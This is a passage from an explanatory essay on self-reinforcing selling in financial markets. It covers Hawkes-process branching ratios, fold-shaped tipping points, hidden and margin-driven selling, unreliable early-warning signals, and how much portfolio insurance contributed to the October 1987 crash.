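Another method needs only the times at which prices changed. It uses the Hawkes model, which seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, price changes arrive at some background rate because of outside news, and each change makes further changes more likely for a while:

rate of price changes now = background rate + what remains of the influence of each earlier change

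The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further changes that one change triggers directly. It plays the same role as κ, and chains of changes die out reliably only if n is below one. In that case, one change from outside leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − n) changes, including itself, and n is also the share of all changes that earlier changes triggered. At n = 0.8, for example, the average chain has five changes, and earlier changes in the chain triggered four of them.

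The two numbers measure different things, however. A typical Hawkes study counts every movement of the mid-price, which is halfway between the best buying and selling offers, and gives a tiny rise the same weight as a large fall. Some of the triggered changes come from market makers updating their quotes and brokers splitting up large orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which uses Chicago Mercantile Exchange data, gives a branching ratio of about 0.80 for messages whose influence fades within about 167 millionths of a second. That kind of feedback has little to do with pension funds selling over several hours. A branching ratio of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a 1 percent fall will turn into a 5 percent fall.

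### The dispute over how close markets are to one

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to data from 1998 to 2010 on the E-mini, a widely traded S&P 500 future. They estimated n in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, assuming that the influence of a price change fades quickly. Their estimates rose from about 0.3 in 1998–2000 to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, and they linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading.

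Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that n was close to one throughout 1998–2011. They used two-month samples and let the influence of each change fade slowly, so that it could last for days. To explain the disagreement, they generated artificial data with a true n of one and applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to it. The method gave estimates below one that rose over the years, much like the original finding. In their view, feedback had become faster, so more of it fell inside a 30-minute window, but its total strength had not changed.

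Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, answered that two-month samples mix quiet and busy days, and the number of price changes per day can vary two- to fivefold within a sample. A model that assumes the same background rate every day attributes the clustering of changes on busy days to changes triggering one another. They tested this on artificial data with no feedback, in which only the level of activity varied from day to day, as it had in the real market. The estimated n was near one for almost the whole 14 years, and a standard test of the model's fit did not detect the problem.

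Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual daily pattern of busy openings and closings, but individual days often depart from it. On 18 September 2007, for example, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than investors expected, and trading jumped. Their method would count much of that jump as feedback.

Later studies mostly support the criticism. Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, let the background rate change during the day and estimated n at 0.41 for Japanese stock index futures. For 28 April 2016, when the Bank of Japan disappointed investors, their estimate was 0.91 with a background rate that could bend only every two hours and 0.48 with a more flexible one. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, also allowed for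 shocks and trends and strongly rejected an n of one in the markets they studied. Wehrli and Sornette (2022) used a similar approach in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* and put n at about 0.8 for the E-mini and 0.6 for the euro–dollar exchange rate.

Sornette took part in two of these three studies, but Omi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion independently. For feedback that ends within a day, the evidence favors an n clearly below one in ordinary trading. Short windows still miss slower feedback, and Filimonov and Sornette conceded in 2012 that this probably made their own figures too low.

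Recent work gives reasons to distrust the precise values on both sides. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examined eight heavily traded American stocks, most of which nearly always had a one-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices. About half the recorded changes in their best quotes came from small delays in combining data from different exchanges. These delays made one real price move appear as two changes less than a millisecond apart, and the model treated the first as the trigger of the second. As a result, it estimated about three times as much triggering within one second from uncorrected data as from cleaned data. Even after cleaning, the total branching ratio depended on how often the analyst let the background rate change, so Lee recommends reporting only the triggering within a fixed time, such as one or ten seconds.

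Herrera-Marín (2026) proved in *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* that even a long record may not be enough to tell how far n is from the threshold. This depends on the number of events multiplied by (1 − n)². If the product is around one, we cannot tell the distance from the data. A million price changes with an estimated n of 0.999 give a product of exactly one. The short windows of the original study reach the same limit at lower values of n. Ten minutes of trading in 1998 contained about 150 price changes, so an estimate of 0.9 would give a product of only 1.5.

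Hardiman and colleagues had no mechanism to explain why a market should stay close to one. Bouchaud later described how systems may drift toward that value by themselves. In an epidemic, people take precautions while infections rise and relax when they fall, which keeps pulling the infection rate back toward the threshold. Something similar could happen if investors adopt riskier rules while markets are calm and drop them after a loss. Portfolio insurance grew fastest in the rising market of 1987, but one episode cannot show that markets generally behave this way.

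### How calm periods mislead

Data from calm periods tend to make both regression slopes too small, because liquidity is good, so sales barely move the price, and many selling rules stay inactive. One rule in Kohli's model halves a client's stock holding once losses pass 15 percent. A year without such a loss contains none of those sales, so a regression on that year would estimate the rule's effect as zero. If each slope is half of what it would be under stress, the estimate of κ is a quarter of the true value. A true κ of one would be estimated as 0.25, which implies that further selling adds only a third to any initial fall.

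Branching ratios estimated from calm periods also tend to be low. In cleaned data, Lee found that price changes triggered more further changes in busier hours, days and months. Wehrli and Sornette's daily estimates for the E-mini stayed within about 0.1 of their average of 0.8, but their 30-minute estimates rose to nearly 1 during the brief crash of 6 May 2010. Mixing calm and turbulent days in one sample can instead push the estimate too high. It is safer to estimate n separately for calm and turbulent periods, with a background rate that can change within each.

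Calculating κ from the rules themselves avoids part of this difficulty, since the analyst can include sales that no recent price fall has triggered. The analyst still has to estimate the price impact, and an average over ordinary days will be too low. In the worked example, an analyst who assumed ordinary liquidity would calculate a κ of 0.5 and expect a 4 percent fall to become 8 percent. With half the liquidity, κ would be 1, and the fall calculated from the same formula would have no limit.

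## Finding the point at which a small shock becomes a crash

When the loop gain is above one, the price falls until the sellers run out of stock, then settles at a lower level. A tipping point is the level of stress, or of automated selling, beyond which the market makes this large drop instead of a small one. To locate it, an analyst has to know the prices at which the rules start and stop selling, which a single average gain does not show.

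### A market with two resting prices

Suppose no automated rule sells anything until the market has fallen 5 percent. Between 5 and 10 percent, each further fall of 1 percent triggers sales that lower the price by another 2 percent, a loop gain of 2. By 10 percent the funds have sold everything, so their selling can take at most 10 percent off the price. If prices recover, the funds buy back on the same schedule. The market can rest only at a price where

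total fall = fall due to news + fall due to automated selling

If the news alone would lower prices by 3 percent, three total declines satisfy this equation: 3, 7 and 13 percent. At 3 percent, no selling rule has been triggered. At 7 percent, the decline is 2 points past the level at which the funds start selling, and their selling adds 4 points to the 3 from the news. At 13 percent, the news accounts for 3 points and the funds' selling for 10.

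The market can't stay down 7 percent for long. If the fall reaches 7.1 percent, automated selling accounts for 4.2 points, the total becomes 7.2 percent, and the fall keeps growing until it reaches 13 percent. If the fall shrinks to 6.9 percent, the funds buy back a little, the total becomes 6.8 percent, and the market recovers until it is down only 3 percent. Economists call the prices at all three levels (down 3, 7 and 13 percent) equilibria. The outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable.

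| Fall due to news alone (%) | Stable totals (%) | Unstable total (%) | Total as news worsens (%) | Total as news improves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 11 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 and 13 | 7 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 and 14 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 16 | none | 16 | 16 |

As the news worsens, the price falls with it one for one until both are down 5 percent. Slightly worse news then takes the price from 5 to just over 15 percent down, because the upper resting price no longer exists. If the news then improves from 6 percent down to 3, the market stays 13 percent down, although the same news left it only 3 percent down before the crash. The market returns to the upper price only when all the bad news has gone. This dependence on the path is called hysteresis.

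On a graph with the severity of the news on the horizontal axis and the price on the vertical axis, the resting prices form a Z. The top stroke is the ordinary market, the bottom stroke is the crashed market, and the diagonal between them is the unstable price. The market drops at the upper right corner and recovers at the lower left corner. Mathematicians call this shape a fold because the line folds back on itself at the corners.

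The same shape appears in a demand curve. Investors normally want more stock at a lower price. An automated selling rule sells more as the price falls, and an analyst can subtract its sales from everyone else's demand. Krause's lecture notes, *Hedging and market crashes*, cover the case of banks that have sold put options and sell stock to protect themselves. With enough of this selling, total demand shrinks over some range as the price falls, and the curve bends back. A small change in information can then cause a large drop in price.

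Whether there is a fold depends on the amount of automated selling. If the funds in the example were a quarter as large, the loop gain for falls between 5 and 10 percent would be 0.5. As the fall caused by the news grew from 5 to 7.5 percent, the total fall would grow steadily from 5 to 10 percent, without a jump.

The gap between the current price and the unstable price measures how large a temporary shock the market can take. When news accounts for a 1 percent fall, a stray sell order would have to push the price down another 8 points to start the cascade. When news accounts for a 4 percent fall, 2 points are enough. One large order can therefore cause a crash before the market reaches the corner of the Z, if it pushes the price past the unstable price.

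The idea of applying this geometry to share prices predates the 1987 crash. According to *Realizing stock market crashes* (2013), the French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory, the general study of such jumps, to explain how living things take shape, and Zeeman proposed a stock market version in 1974. It fell out of favor after heavy criticism. A fold is easy to draw but hard to demonstrate in a real market. Some evidence comes from the market for borrowed shares, which traders need in order to sell stock they do not own. *Wobbly Equilibrium* derives a backward-bending demand curve from the fees for such loans. Large, sudden changes in the amount of borrowed stock sold were most common in the stocks that met its condition for a bend.

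### How hidden selling makes a market less liquid

The sales in October 1987 looked far too small to explain the fall that followed. Leland, in his review for Foresight, puts portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October at about $6 billion, less than 0.2 percent of the $3.5 trillion that American stocks were worth that morning. If those sales alone caused a 20 percent fall, then investors bought only 0.01 percent more stock for each 1 percent drop in price. The standard model of investors' demand, with reasonable values for risk and return, predicts that they would buy about 17 percent more for the same drop. By that estimate, the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by roughly 0.012 percent.

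Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, explained the gap by changing one assumption. In the standard model, investors have a fixed opinion of what stocks are worth, so a lower price is a bargain. Gennotte and Leland let investors learn from the price. Their market contains informed investors, who have some private knowledge of companies' prospects; uninformed investors, who see little besides the price; and rule-followers, who sell as prices fall whatever they think of the companies. Random buying and selling keeps anyone from working out exactly what the informed investors know.

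When the price falls, an uninformed investor has to guess why. Informed investors may have sold on bad news, so the stock is worth less and the lower price is not a bargain. Or someone may have sold for reasons unrelated to the companies. Selling is hidden when it follows a fixed rule but other traders cannot tell it apart from selling on bad news. Uninformed investors partly mistake hidden selling for selling on bad news, so they lower their estimate of the stock's value and decline to buy.

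The algebra shows how bad the mistake can be. Gennotte and Leland built on an older model by Grossman and Stiglitz, which has informed and uninformed investors but no rule-followers. As Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, set it out, an uninformed investor can extract only one number from the price:

informed investors' signal − C × stock supplied

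C = risk aversion × variance of the error in the signal ÷ informed share of investors

A small unexpected sale looks like worse news when fewer investors are informed. With risk aversion and variance both set to 1, C is 2 if half of all investors are informed and 50 if only 2 percent are. When C is 50, an unexpected sale of 0.01 units of stock looks exactly like a signal that is half a unit worse.

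The formulas also give the effect on liquidity. Suppose that 2 percent of investors are informed, the variance of the stock's true value is also 1, and the random supply has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then, for each dollar the price falls, uninformed investors lower their estimate of the stock's value by about 99 cents, so the stock looks only about one cent cheaper relative to its value and they buy hardly any more of it. If they know that the extra stock comes from a rule, they don't change their estimate, and the same sale lowers the price by only about a twenty-fifth as much.

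Loop gain is proportional to price impact, so with these values hidden selling can produce a fold with about a twenty-fifth of the automated selling required in a well-informed market. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* (Jacobs, 1997) reports Gennotte and Leland's own example, in which insured assets worth 5 percent of the market set off a 30 percent fall if other investors know nothing of the insurers' plans, and a 1 percent fall if they know them fully. In a later summary, Leland writes that knowing the selling is forced cuts its impact by almost 99 percent in their calibrated example.

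The cases between total ignorance and full knowledge matter more in practice. The next table uses the Grossman-Stiglitz formulas and the values above to show what happens when some uninformed investors learn that the selling follows a rule and the others keep interpreting prices as before. The market is the earlier one with two resting prices, and its loop gain of 2 is assumed to have come from hidden selling.

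| Uninformed investors who know (%) | Price impact (% of impact when hidden) | Loop gain between 5% and 10% | Total fall after 6% of bad news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.58 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.15 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.08 | 6.1 |

The first 5 percent remove the fold, and most of the benefit is reached by 10 percent. The exact figures depend on the chosen values, but the pattern occurs because a few confident buyers who can act in time make a large difference when almost nobody else is willing to buy.

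Ozsoylev (2008), in *Amplification and asymmetry in crashes and frenzies*, gives the condition for a fold in a simplified version of the model, with one informed trader and hedging that everybody knows about. The market has a single price that moves smoothly if this sum always rises with the price:

price + A × stock the rule-followers sell at that price

Here A is how far the price must fall before the other investors will buy one more unit of stock, given what they believe about its value. The sum always rises if the loop gain stays below one at every price. Even then, rule-following makes large falls more common than large rises if the rules sell faster as the price falls than they buy as it rises. Ozsoylev quotes a 2003 count in which nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 since 1947 were falls.

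These models have one round of trading, and a "crash" in them means that slightly worse news would have produced a much lower price. They therefore can't predict how many hours a fall will take or whether buyers will arrive in time.

As support, Leland cites the Japanese government's sale, a year after the crash, of over $24 billion of shares in one company, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, in a single day. That was four times what the insurers had sold across all stocks, yet the effect on the price was negligible, both when the government announced the sale and on the day it took place. Everyone knew the government was selling as part of a privatization policy. But the announcement also gave buyers time to raise money, so we can't tell from this case how much it helped that buyers knew who was selling and why, and how much it helped that they had time to prepare.

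Prices can also fall when traders learn about a selling rule. Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer (1992) describe how in *Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987*. Portfolio insurers buy as prices rise, and traders who underestimate how much insurance there is mistake some of those purchases for signs of good news. The price climbs too high, then falls when traders learn the true amount and correct their mistake. In both accounts, it helps if traders know about the rule from the start, but disclosing it late in a long rise might start the fall that disclosure was meant to prevent.

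### Two other routes to a jump

Buyers in Gennotte and Leland's model hold back because they misjudge the stock, but buyers can also hold back because they have run out of money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2006), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, modeled dealers who buy from sellers in a hurry and wait for other buyers to arrive. The dealers borrow part of the money for their positions and pay the rest, the margin, from their own capital.

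A dealer with $1.5 million of capital can hold 300 S&P 500 futures contracts when the margin on each is $5,000. In October 1987 the margin rose to $15,000, at which the same capital supports only 100 contracts, so the dealer has to sell 200. In what Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a margin spiral, these sales make the market less liquid and prices more volatile, and the extra volatility may lead lenders to raise margins again.

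A loss spiral can occur without a change in the margin. If the dealer holds 300 contracts and the index falls by one point, the loss is 300 × $500, or $150,000. The remaining $1.35 million supports 270 contracts, so the dealer sells 30 into a falling market, which lowers the value of the rest. The two spirals reinforce each other, so their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

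The market again has two stable states. In one, trading is easy, margins are low and dealers can afford to keep it easy. In the other, trading is difficult, margins are high and dealers cannot afford to improve it. When dealers have plenty of capital, only the first state is possible. As their capital shrinks, it reaches a level at which even a tiny further loss makes liquidity drop abruptly. Dealers usually own more stock than they have sold short, so they are more likely to reach that level when prices are falling.

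In a crisis, a lender who knows that the price is low only because buyers are late can safely ask for a lower margin, since the price has less far to fall. Margins worsen the crisis when lenders set them from recent price changes and cannot tell a shortage of buyers from bad news. These lenders make much the same error as Gennotte and Leland's uninformed investors, but the harm comes through dealers' capital instead of through opinions about value.

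Cespa and Vives (2025), in *Market opacity and fragility*, model a market without even that error. No one in the model has private information about the stock's value or follows a fixed selling rule. Two groups of investors arrive one after the other, each wanting to shed risk, and dealers act as intermediaries between them. The only thing that may be hidden is the order flow, meaning what the first group bought or sold.

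If the second group can see that the first has sold heavily, its members can buy at the low price and expect a profit, which adds liquidity. If they cannot see the earlier sales, some of them unknowingly add to the selling, and only the dealers are left to absorb the total. Uncertainty about what others have done also makes prices riskier, and a price that depends mostly on one group's trades can become self-fulfilling.

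Investors normally trade less when trading becomes more expensive, which gives the market time to recover. When order flow is opaque enough, they can instead trade more as it becomes more expensive. Cespa and Vives find that the market can have several resting states if, in addition to this opacity, dealers tolerate little risk, investors' needs vary widely, and the security's value is very uncertain. An unexpected rise in uncertainty can then move the market from ample liquidity to almost none. Liquidity returns when the uncertainty passes, whereas in the example with the Z the market stayed down after the cause had gone.

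Opacity also makes a market depend more on its regular dealers. If a computer fault or cyberattack removes a few of them, liquidity may collapse in an opaque market but falls only a little in a transparent one. In the model, however, the total cost of trading first falls and then rises as order flow becomes more visible, even though investors and dealers together are better off.

An analyst who knows only that liquidity vanished cannot tell which of these mechanisms was at work, and each calls for different data.

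| Model | What people cannot see | How that deepens the fall | What to measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennotte and Leland | Which sales follow a rule | Uninformed investors do not buy | Holdings under selling rules, and how many buyers know of them |
| Brunnermeier and Pedersen | Whether a fall comes from news or a shortage of buyers | Lenders raise margins and dealers sell | Dealers' spare capital, and how lenders set margins |
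| Cespa and Vives | Orders that others have already placed | Investors add to the selling instead of buying | Who can see order flow, and how many dealers are always present |

### Crashes without automated selling

Hidden selling can produce a crash, but crashes can also happen without it, so a crash alone does not prove that there was hidden selling. Barlevy and Veronesi (2003), in *Rational panics and stock market crashes*, model a market with informed and uninformed traders but no portfolio insurance. As the price drops, the uninformed traders conclude that the informed ones have had bad news. They reduce their demand, which lowers the price further and makes them more confident that the news is bad. A crash can happen this way even when companies are doing well.

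In Gennotte and Leland's model without rule-followers, a one-dollar fall in price lowers uninformed investors' estimate of the asset's value by less than a dollar, so they still buy slightly more. Barlevy and Veronesi in effect find a range of prices in which the estimate falls by more than the price, so these investors buy less as the price falls, even without automated selling. Banning automated selling rules would therefore not prevent this kind of crash, but adding them to a market already close to one would probably bring the tipping point nearer.

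Pálvölgyi and Venter proved that the Grossman-Stiglitz model has exactly one equilibrium in which the price moves continuously with news and supply. In that equilibrium the price is a linear function of the single number given earlier, so it never jumps. The proof relies on each price corresponding to only one value of that number. If two different prices went with the same value, a continuous price function would have to take every price between them along more than one path, and some price would then correspond to two values. This result supports Gennotte and Leland, because adding enough hidden selling to the continuous equilibrium produces a jump that was not there before.

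But the same model also has equilibria in which the price can jump even without rule-followers. Pálvölgyi and Venter constructed them by dividing the possible combinations of news and supply into separate regions and giving each region its own range of prices. An uninformed investor can then tell from the price which region the market is in. That may be enough to distinguish good news with heavy selling, which they call a liquidity crisis, from bad news with little selling, which they call a fundamental crisis. A small change in news or supply makes the price jump if it moves the market from one region to another.

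These jumps come from investors knowing more than in the usual equilibrium, whereas Gennotte and Leland's come from investors misreading a sale. They also require everyone to attach the same meaning to each range of prices, an assumption the model does not explain. There are so many ways to draw these ranges that the theory hardly predicts when a real market would crash. I would not treat it as a rival explanation of any particular crash, but it does show that a sudden jump can happen without a mechanical seller. Hidden selling is one of several sufficient causes, and evidence for it has to come from the orders.

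### Why early-warning signs are unreliable

An analyst who cannot see the orders might hope to detect an approaching tipping point from prices alone. Ecologists and climate scientists look for tipping points using a method based on critical slowing down. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) explains that a system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, which increases both the variance of its fluctuations and their autocorrelation (the correlation between one measurement and the next).

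Suppose a fraction φ of any disturbance is left after one day, and fresh disturbances of the same average size arrive daily. The autocorrelation from one day to the next is then φ, and

variance = variance of one day's disturbance ÷ (1 − φ²)

When φ, the fraction of a disturbance left over after each step, is 0.5, the variance is 1.3 times that of a single disturbance. It is 5.3 times at 0.9 and about 10 times at 0.95. If the leftover fraction comes from rounds of automated selling, φ rises with the loop gain, so variance and autocorrelation should both grow as the gain approaches one.

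Tests on markets have given conflicting results. *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) reported critical slowing down in several stock markets around the bubble connected with the global financial crisis. It also reported flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. A paper by Vishweshwa Guttal, cited in *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024), found rising variability but no critical slowing down before financial meltdowns. Rising variability alone is weak evidence of a tipping point, because a run of important news also produces it.

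*Where does the criticality live?* (2026) tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose before seven cascades in cryptocurrency perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date. Exchanges for these contracts automatically close the positions of borrowers who run short of margin. The signals differed from one cascade to the next, which is another sign that they may be unreliable as warnings. Such a test involves many choices. Daily or hourly returns are unsuitable because, in an efficient market, each return is almost uncorrelated with the one before. The study therefore measured how far the logarithm of the price lay from its recent average, and did the same with measures of borrowing and trading. It repeated the test with many window lengths, since a trend that appears under only one is probably a fluke.

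In the market with two resting prices, a crash can come without warning. Until prices have fallen 5 percent, no rule triggers a sale, so the loop gain is zero and small disturbances die out without causing further selling. At 5 percent the gain jumps to 2. Because it doesn't rise gradually toward one, the statistics have nothing to detect. Stop-loss orders and margin limits often work like this. A large sell order that pushes the price past the unstable level also gives no warning, and when stress builds within hours, there are too few observations to measure a slower recovery.

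False alarms are just as serious. Suppose a signal appears before 80 percent of crashes and also in 5 percent of ordinary months, and that a crash comes once in ten years. Over ten years, the signal would produce about six false alarms and at most one correct one, so a given alarm has roughly a one in eight chance of being right. A study that covers only the months before known crashes leaves out the false alarms.

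Rising variance is still a reason to recheck the thresholds. If the analyst can get the rules and the sizes of the holdings, it is better to calculate the unstable price directly and compare its distance from today's price with the largest order the market is likely to receive. In the example, that distance shrinks from 8 points to 2 as the cost of bad news rises from 1 to 4 percent, while variance and autocorrelation do not change.

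## Judging how much automated selling caused the 1987 crash

Heavy automated selling can coincide with a crash without causing most of it. Bad news may lower prices, and the selling rules may then respond without adding much to the fall. If each 1 percent of the total fall triggers automated sales that lower the price by κ percent, then κ, the loop gain, is also the share of the fall that automated selling caused. In a 30 percent fall, insurers' sales would account for 15 points if κ averaged 0.5, but less than one point if it averaged 0.03.

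Official inquiries disagreed almost that widely. *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988) reprinted a comparison of them by Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner. Karmel likened the inquiries to *Rashomon*, the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. She thought all of them were biased, but that their bias did not make them wrong. The stock market's regulator put much of the blame on futures, while the futures regulator and the main futures exchange largely cleared them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, declined to take a position.

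### The amounts behind the cascade diagnosis

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms made the fullest case for a cascade, driven by a few institutions that sold without regard to price. It estimated that the insurers' formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion within a few days. Insurers and index arbitrageurs actually sold much less:

| | Futures sold by insurers ($m) | Share of futures sales, excluding locals (%) | Stock sold by insurers ($m) | Share of large institutions' stock sales (%) | Stock sold by arbitrageurs ($m) | Share of large institutions' stock sales (%) |
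|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 Oct | 534 | 14 | – | – | – | – |
| Thu 15 Oct | 968 | 19 | 257 | 7 | 717 | 20 |
| Fri 16 Oct | 2,123 | 26 | 566 | 11 | 1,592 | 31 |
| Mon 19 Oct | 4,037 | 43 | 1,748 | 22 | 1,774 | 22 |
| Tue 20 Oct | 2,818 | 38 | 698 | 11 | 128 | 2 |

Portfolio insurers' share of Monday's trading depends heavily on the total used for comparison. They made 43 percent of futures sales excluding those by locals, who usually resell within the day, and 21 percent including them. The insurers' stock sales were 22 percent of large institutions' sales, but only 8 percent of all trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

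Adding the arbitrageurs' stock sales to the insurers' futures sales would also double-count, because an arbitrageur who buys futures from an insurer and sells shares is passing on the same sale. The insurers' own sales on Monday therefore totaled about $5.8 billion. Just three insurers sold $2.8 billion of the futures, and sell programs by three insurers accounted for nearly all of the stock.

The SEC's staff took a more moderate view. According to Karmel's article in Grundfest, the staff concluded that futures trading had significantly accelerated and worsened the crash but was not its sole cause. The staff also argued that prices now adjusted first in the futures market and that futures strategies had made stock trading faster and more concentrated.

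### Who was selling on balance

One argument against blaming the crash mainly on automated selling is that other investors sold more. In *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, written for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988) estimated that portfolio insurers' futures sales on Monday equaled 20 to 30 percent of the value of all sales in New York. They concluded that other investors exerted three to five times as much selling pressure.

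The staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, reached a similar view in their *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988). They counted arbitrage sales of nearly 38 million shares on each of the two days, Friday and Monday. That was about 11 percent of New York volume on Friday but only 6 percent on Monday, when prices fell almost five times as far. In Monday's first half hour, one mutual fund group sold 17.5 million shares, nearly three times as many as the arbitrageurs sold. The staff accepted that portfolio insurance and arbitrage together might produce brief gaps between futures and stock prices, but they held that such gaps resulted from a change in the general price level and did not cause it.

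The CFTC staff pointed out that computer-assisted sales of stock baskets unrelated to futures came to 52 million shares on Monday, well above the arbitrage total. This is good evidence that arbitrage was not the main route by which selling reached New York. It is not evidence that portfolio insurers were blameless, because by the Task Force's account, most of these sales came from insurers who had switched from futures to stocks.

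Gross sales are also a poor measure of pressure, because many institutions were buying and selling on the same day. Mutual funds sold more stock than the insurers did on Monday, but they bought nearly as much as they sold. Subtracting sales from purchases in the Task Force's figures gives a different picture:

| Net purchases on 19 October | Stock ($m) | Futures ($m) | Both ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
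| Portfolio insurers | −1,299 | −3,924 | −5,223 |
| Mutual funds | −221 | +124 | −97 |
| Other pension funds | +606 | −184 | +422 |
| Trading-oriented investors | −435 | +1,920 | +1,485 |
| Other financial institutions | +1,275 | −205 | +1,070 |

The stock column includes arbitrage sales, but the Task Force listed the arbitrageurs' matching futures purchases, about $1.5 billion net, as a separate group. Insurers were the only institutions that were large net sellers. The sample leaves out individuals, smaller institutional accounts and some brokers' trades, and it covers only about $8 billion of the $21 billion of stock sold. But its purchases and sales of stock nearly match. Since every share sold has a buyer, the traders outside the sample cannot have been large net sellers as a group, although some may have sold to others in that group.

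So the fact that most sellers were not insurers is beside the point. The net figures still don't show that the insurers caused the fall, because prices can drop without any group selling on balance if everyone lowers their valuation of stocks at once. The figures show who most needed a buyer, and the next question is how far prices had to fall before one appeared.

Miller and colleagues established that large sell orders were waiting in both Chicago and New York on Monday morning, so the selling did not simply start in Chicago and spread to a calm New York. During the day, buyers in Chicago absorbed futures equivalent to 85 million shares, and arbitrage did not pass this selling back to New York. Without a futures market, portfolio insurers might have sold that amount directly on the stock exchange. The fund managers CFTC staff interviewed said they would have sold stocks if they had been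 unable to hedge with futures.

### Could such small sales move the market so far?

Leland and Rubinstein defended portfolio insurance on the grounds that its sales were small. They wrote in a 1988 article, quoted by Kyle and Obizhaeva, that they doubted selling one share in every 500 could lower the market by 20 percent. Leland, working later with Gennotte, instead took the mismatch between small sales and a large fall in prices as a sign that buyers had misread the sales.

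Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz gave the defense a theoretical basis with their 1989 model of competitive markets. According to Kyle and Obizhaeva, the model implied that the insurers' sales would lower prices by roughly 0.3 percent, about a hundredth of the actual fall of 32 percent. The reasoning is that investors expect to earn perhaps 5 to 7 percent a year more on stocks than on safe assets in return for bearing the risk of the whole market. Someone who buys a small part of the market from an insurer and holds it for a few days bears far less risk, and should accept a far smaller discount.

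That reasoning assumes that plenty of investors have money ready and know the sales don't reflect bad news. Many potential buyers in October 1987 had neither the money nor that knowledge. The calculation therefore describes what should have happened in a well-informed market better than it shows what actually happened.

Kyle and Obizhaeva started with the prices that large orders had obtained. They had data on more than 400,000 orders that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 when moving money from one manager to another. Applying results for single stocks to the whole market was difficult, so they measured time by trading activity instead of by the clock.

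Kyle and Obizhaeva's example compares a typical large stock with the American market of recent years. The market has 6,750 times the stock's dollar volume and half its volatility, so it transfers 3,375 times as much risk a day. In their theory, the pace of trading rises with the two-thirds power of the risk transferred, so the market trades 225 times faster. Selling 10 percent of one day's volume in the whole market therefore resembles selling 10 percent of the stock's volume every day for 225 days. That would be about 9 percent of the company's shares, enough to lower its price by about 9 percent. A stock with a daily volatility of 2 percent typically moves by 2 × √225, or 30 percent, in 225 days, so a 9 percent drop is three-tenths of a typical move. For the market, three-tenths of a typical daily move of 1 percent is 0.3 percent. The usual method, which compares one day of trading in the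 market with one day in the stock, gives only 0.04 percent.

Their formula for a sale of any size, before compounding, is

price fall (%) = 0.05 × (daily dollar volume ÷ $40 million)^(1/3) × (daily volatility ÷ 2%)^(4/3) × percentage of daily volume sold

In October 1987, stocks and futures together normally traded $20.6 billion a day, or $31.7 billion in 2005 dollars, with a daily volatility of 1.35 percent. Portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion in the five trading days to 20 October, about 67 percent of a normal day's volume. The formula gives a price fall of 0.05 × 9.25 × 0.59 × 67, or about 18 percent, which is 16.8 percent after compounding.

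| Method | Predicted fall from insurers' sales (%) |
|---|---|
| Brennan and Schwartz's model | About 0.3 |
| Selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 1% | 0.6 |
| Square-root formula | 1.1 |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva, purchases subtracted | 9.7 to 13.8 |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva, all sales | 11.9 to 16.8 |
| Actual fall in the Dow | 32 |
| Actual fall in S&P 500 futures | 40 |

The ranges come from measuring normal volume and volatility over different periods before the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva regard their prediction as similar enough to the actual fall to suggest that insurers' selling played a dominant part. It's a much better match than the older methods give, but even the highest figure is only about half of the fall in the Dow. (Kyle had served on the Task Force's staff, as the article discloses.)

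Their result also depends on an assumption that does not follow from their theory. In the 2019 version of the paper, Kyle and Obizhaeva acknowledge that they can explain crashes only if price impact is proportional to the amount sold. If impact instead grows with the square root of the amount sold, the same theory gives the 1.1 percent in the table. The square root fitted their full set of orders somewhat better, while proportional impact fitted slightly better for the largest 1 percent of orders in the most active stocks. Large orders are the relevant ones here, but the average order in the data was about 4 percent of a day's volume in one stock. The insurers' sales were 67 percent of a day's volume in the entire market, far outside the range of the data.

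Dividing these predictions by the actual fall gives a range for κ. On a logarithmic scale, which allows for compounding, the square-root formula implies an average of about 0.03 over the five days, and Kyle and Obizhaeva's highest figure implies about 0.47. Even at the top of the range, each round of selling was on average smaller than the one before. κ could still have been above one for a few hours, most likely on Monday afternoon.

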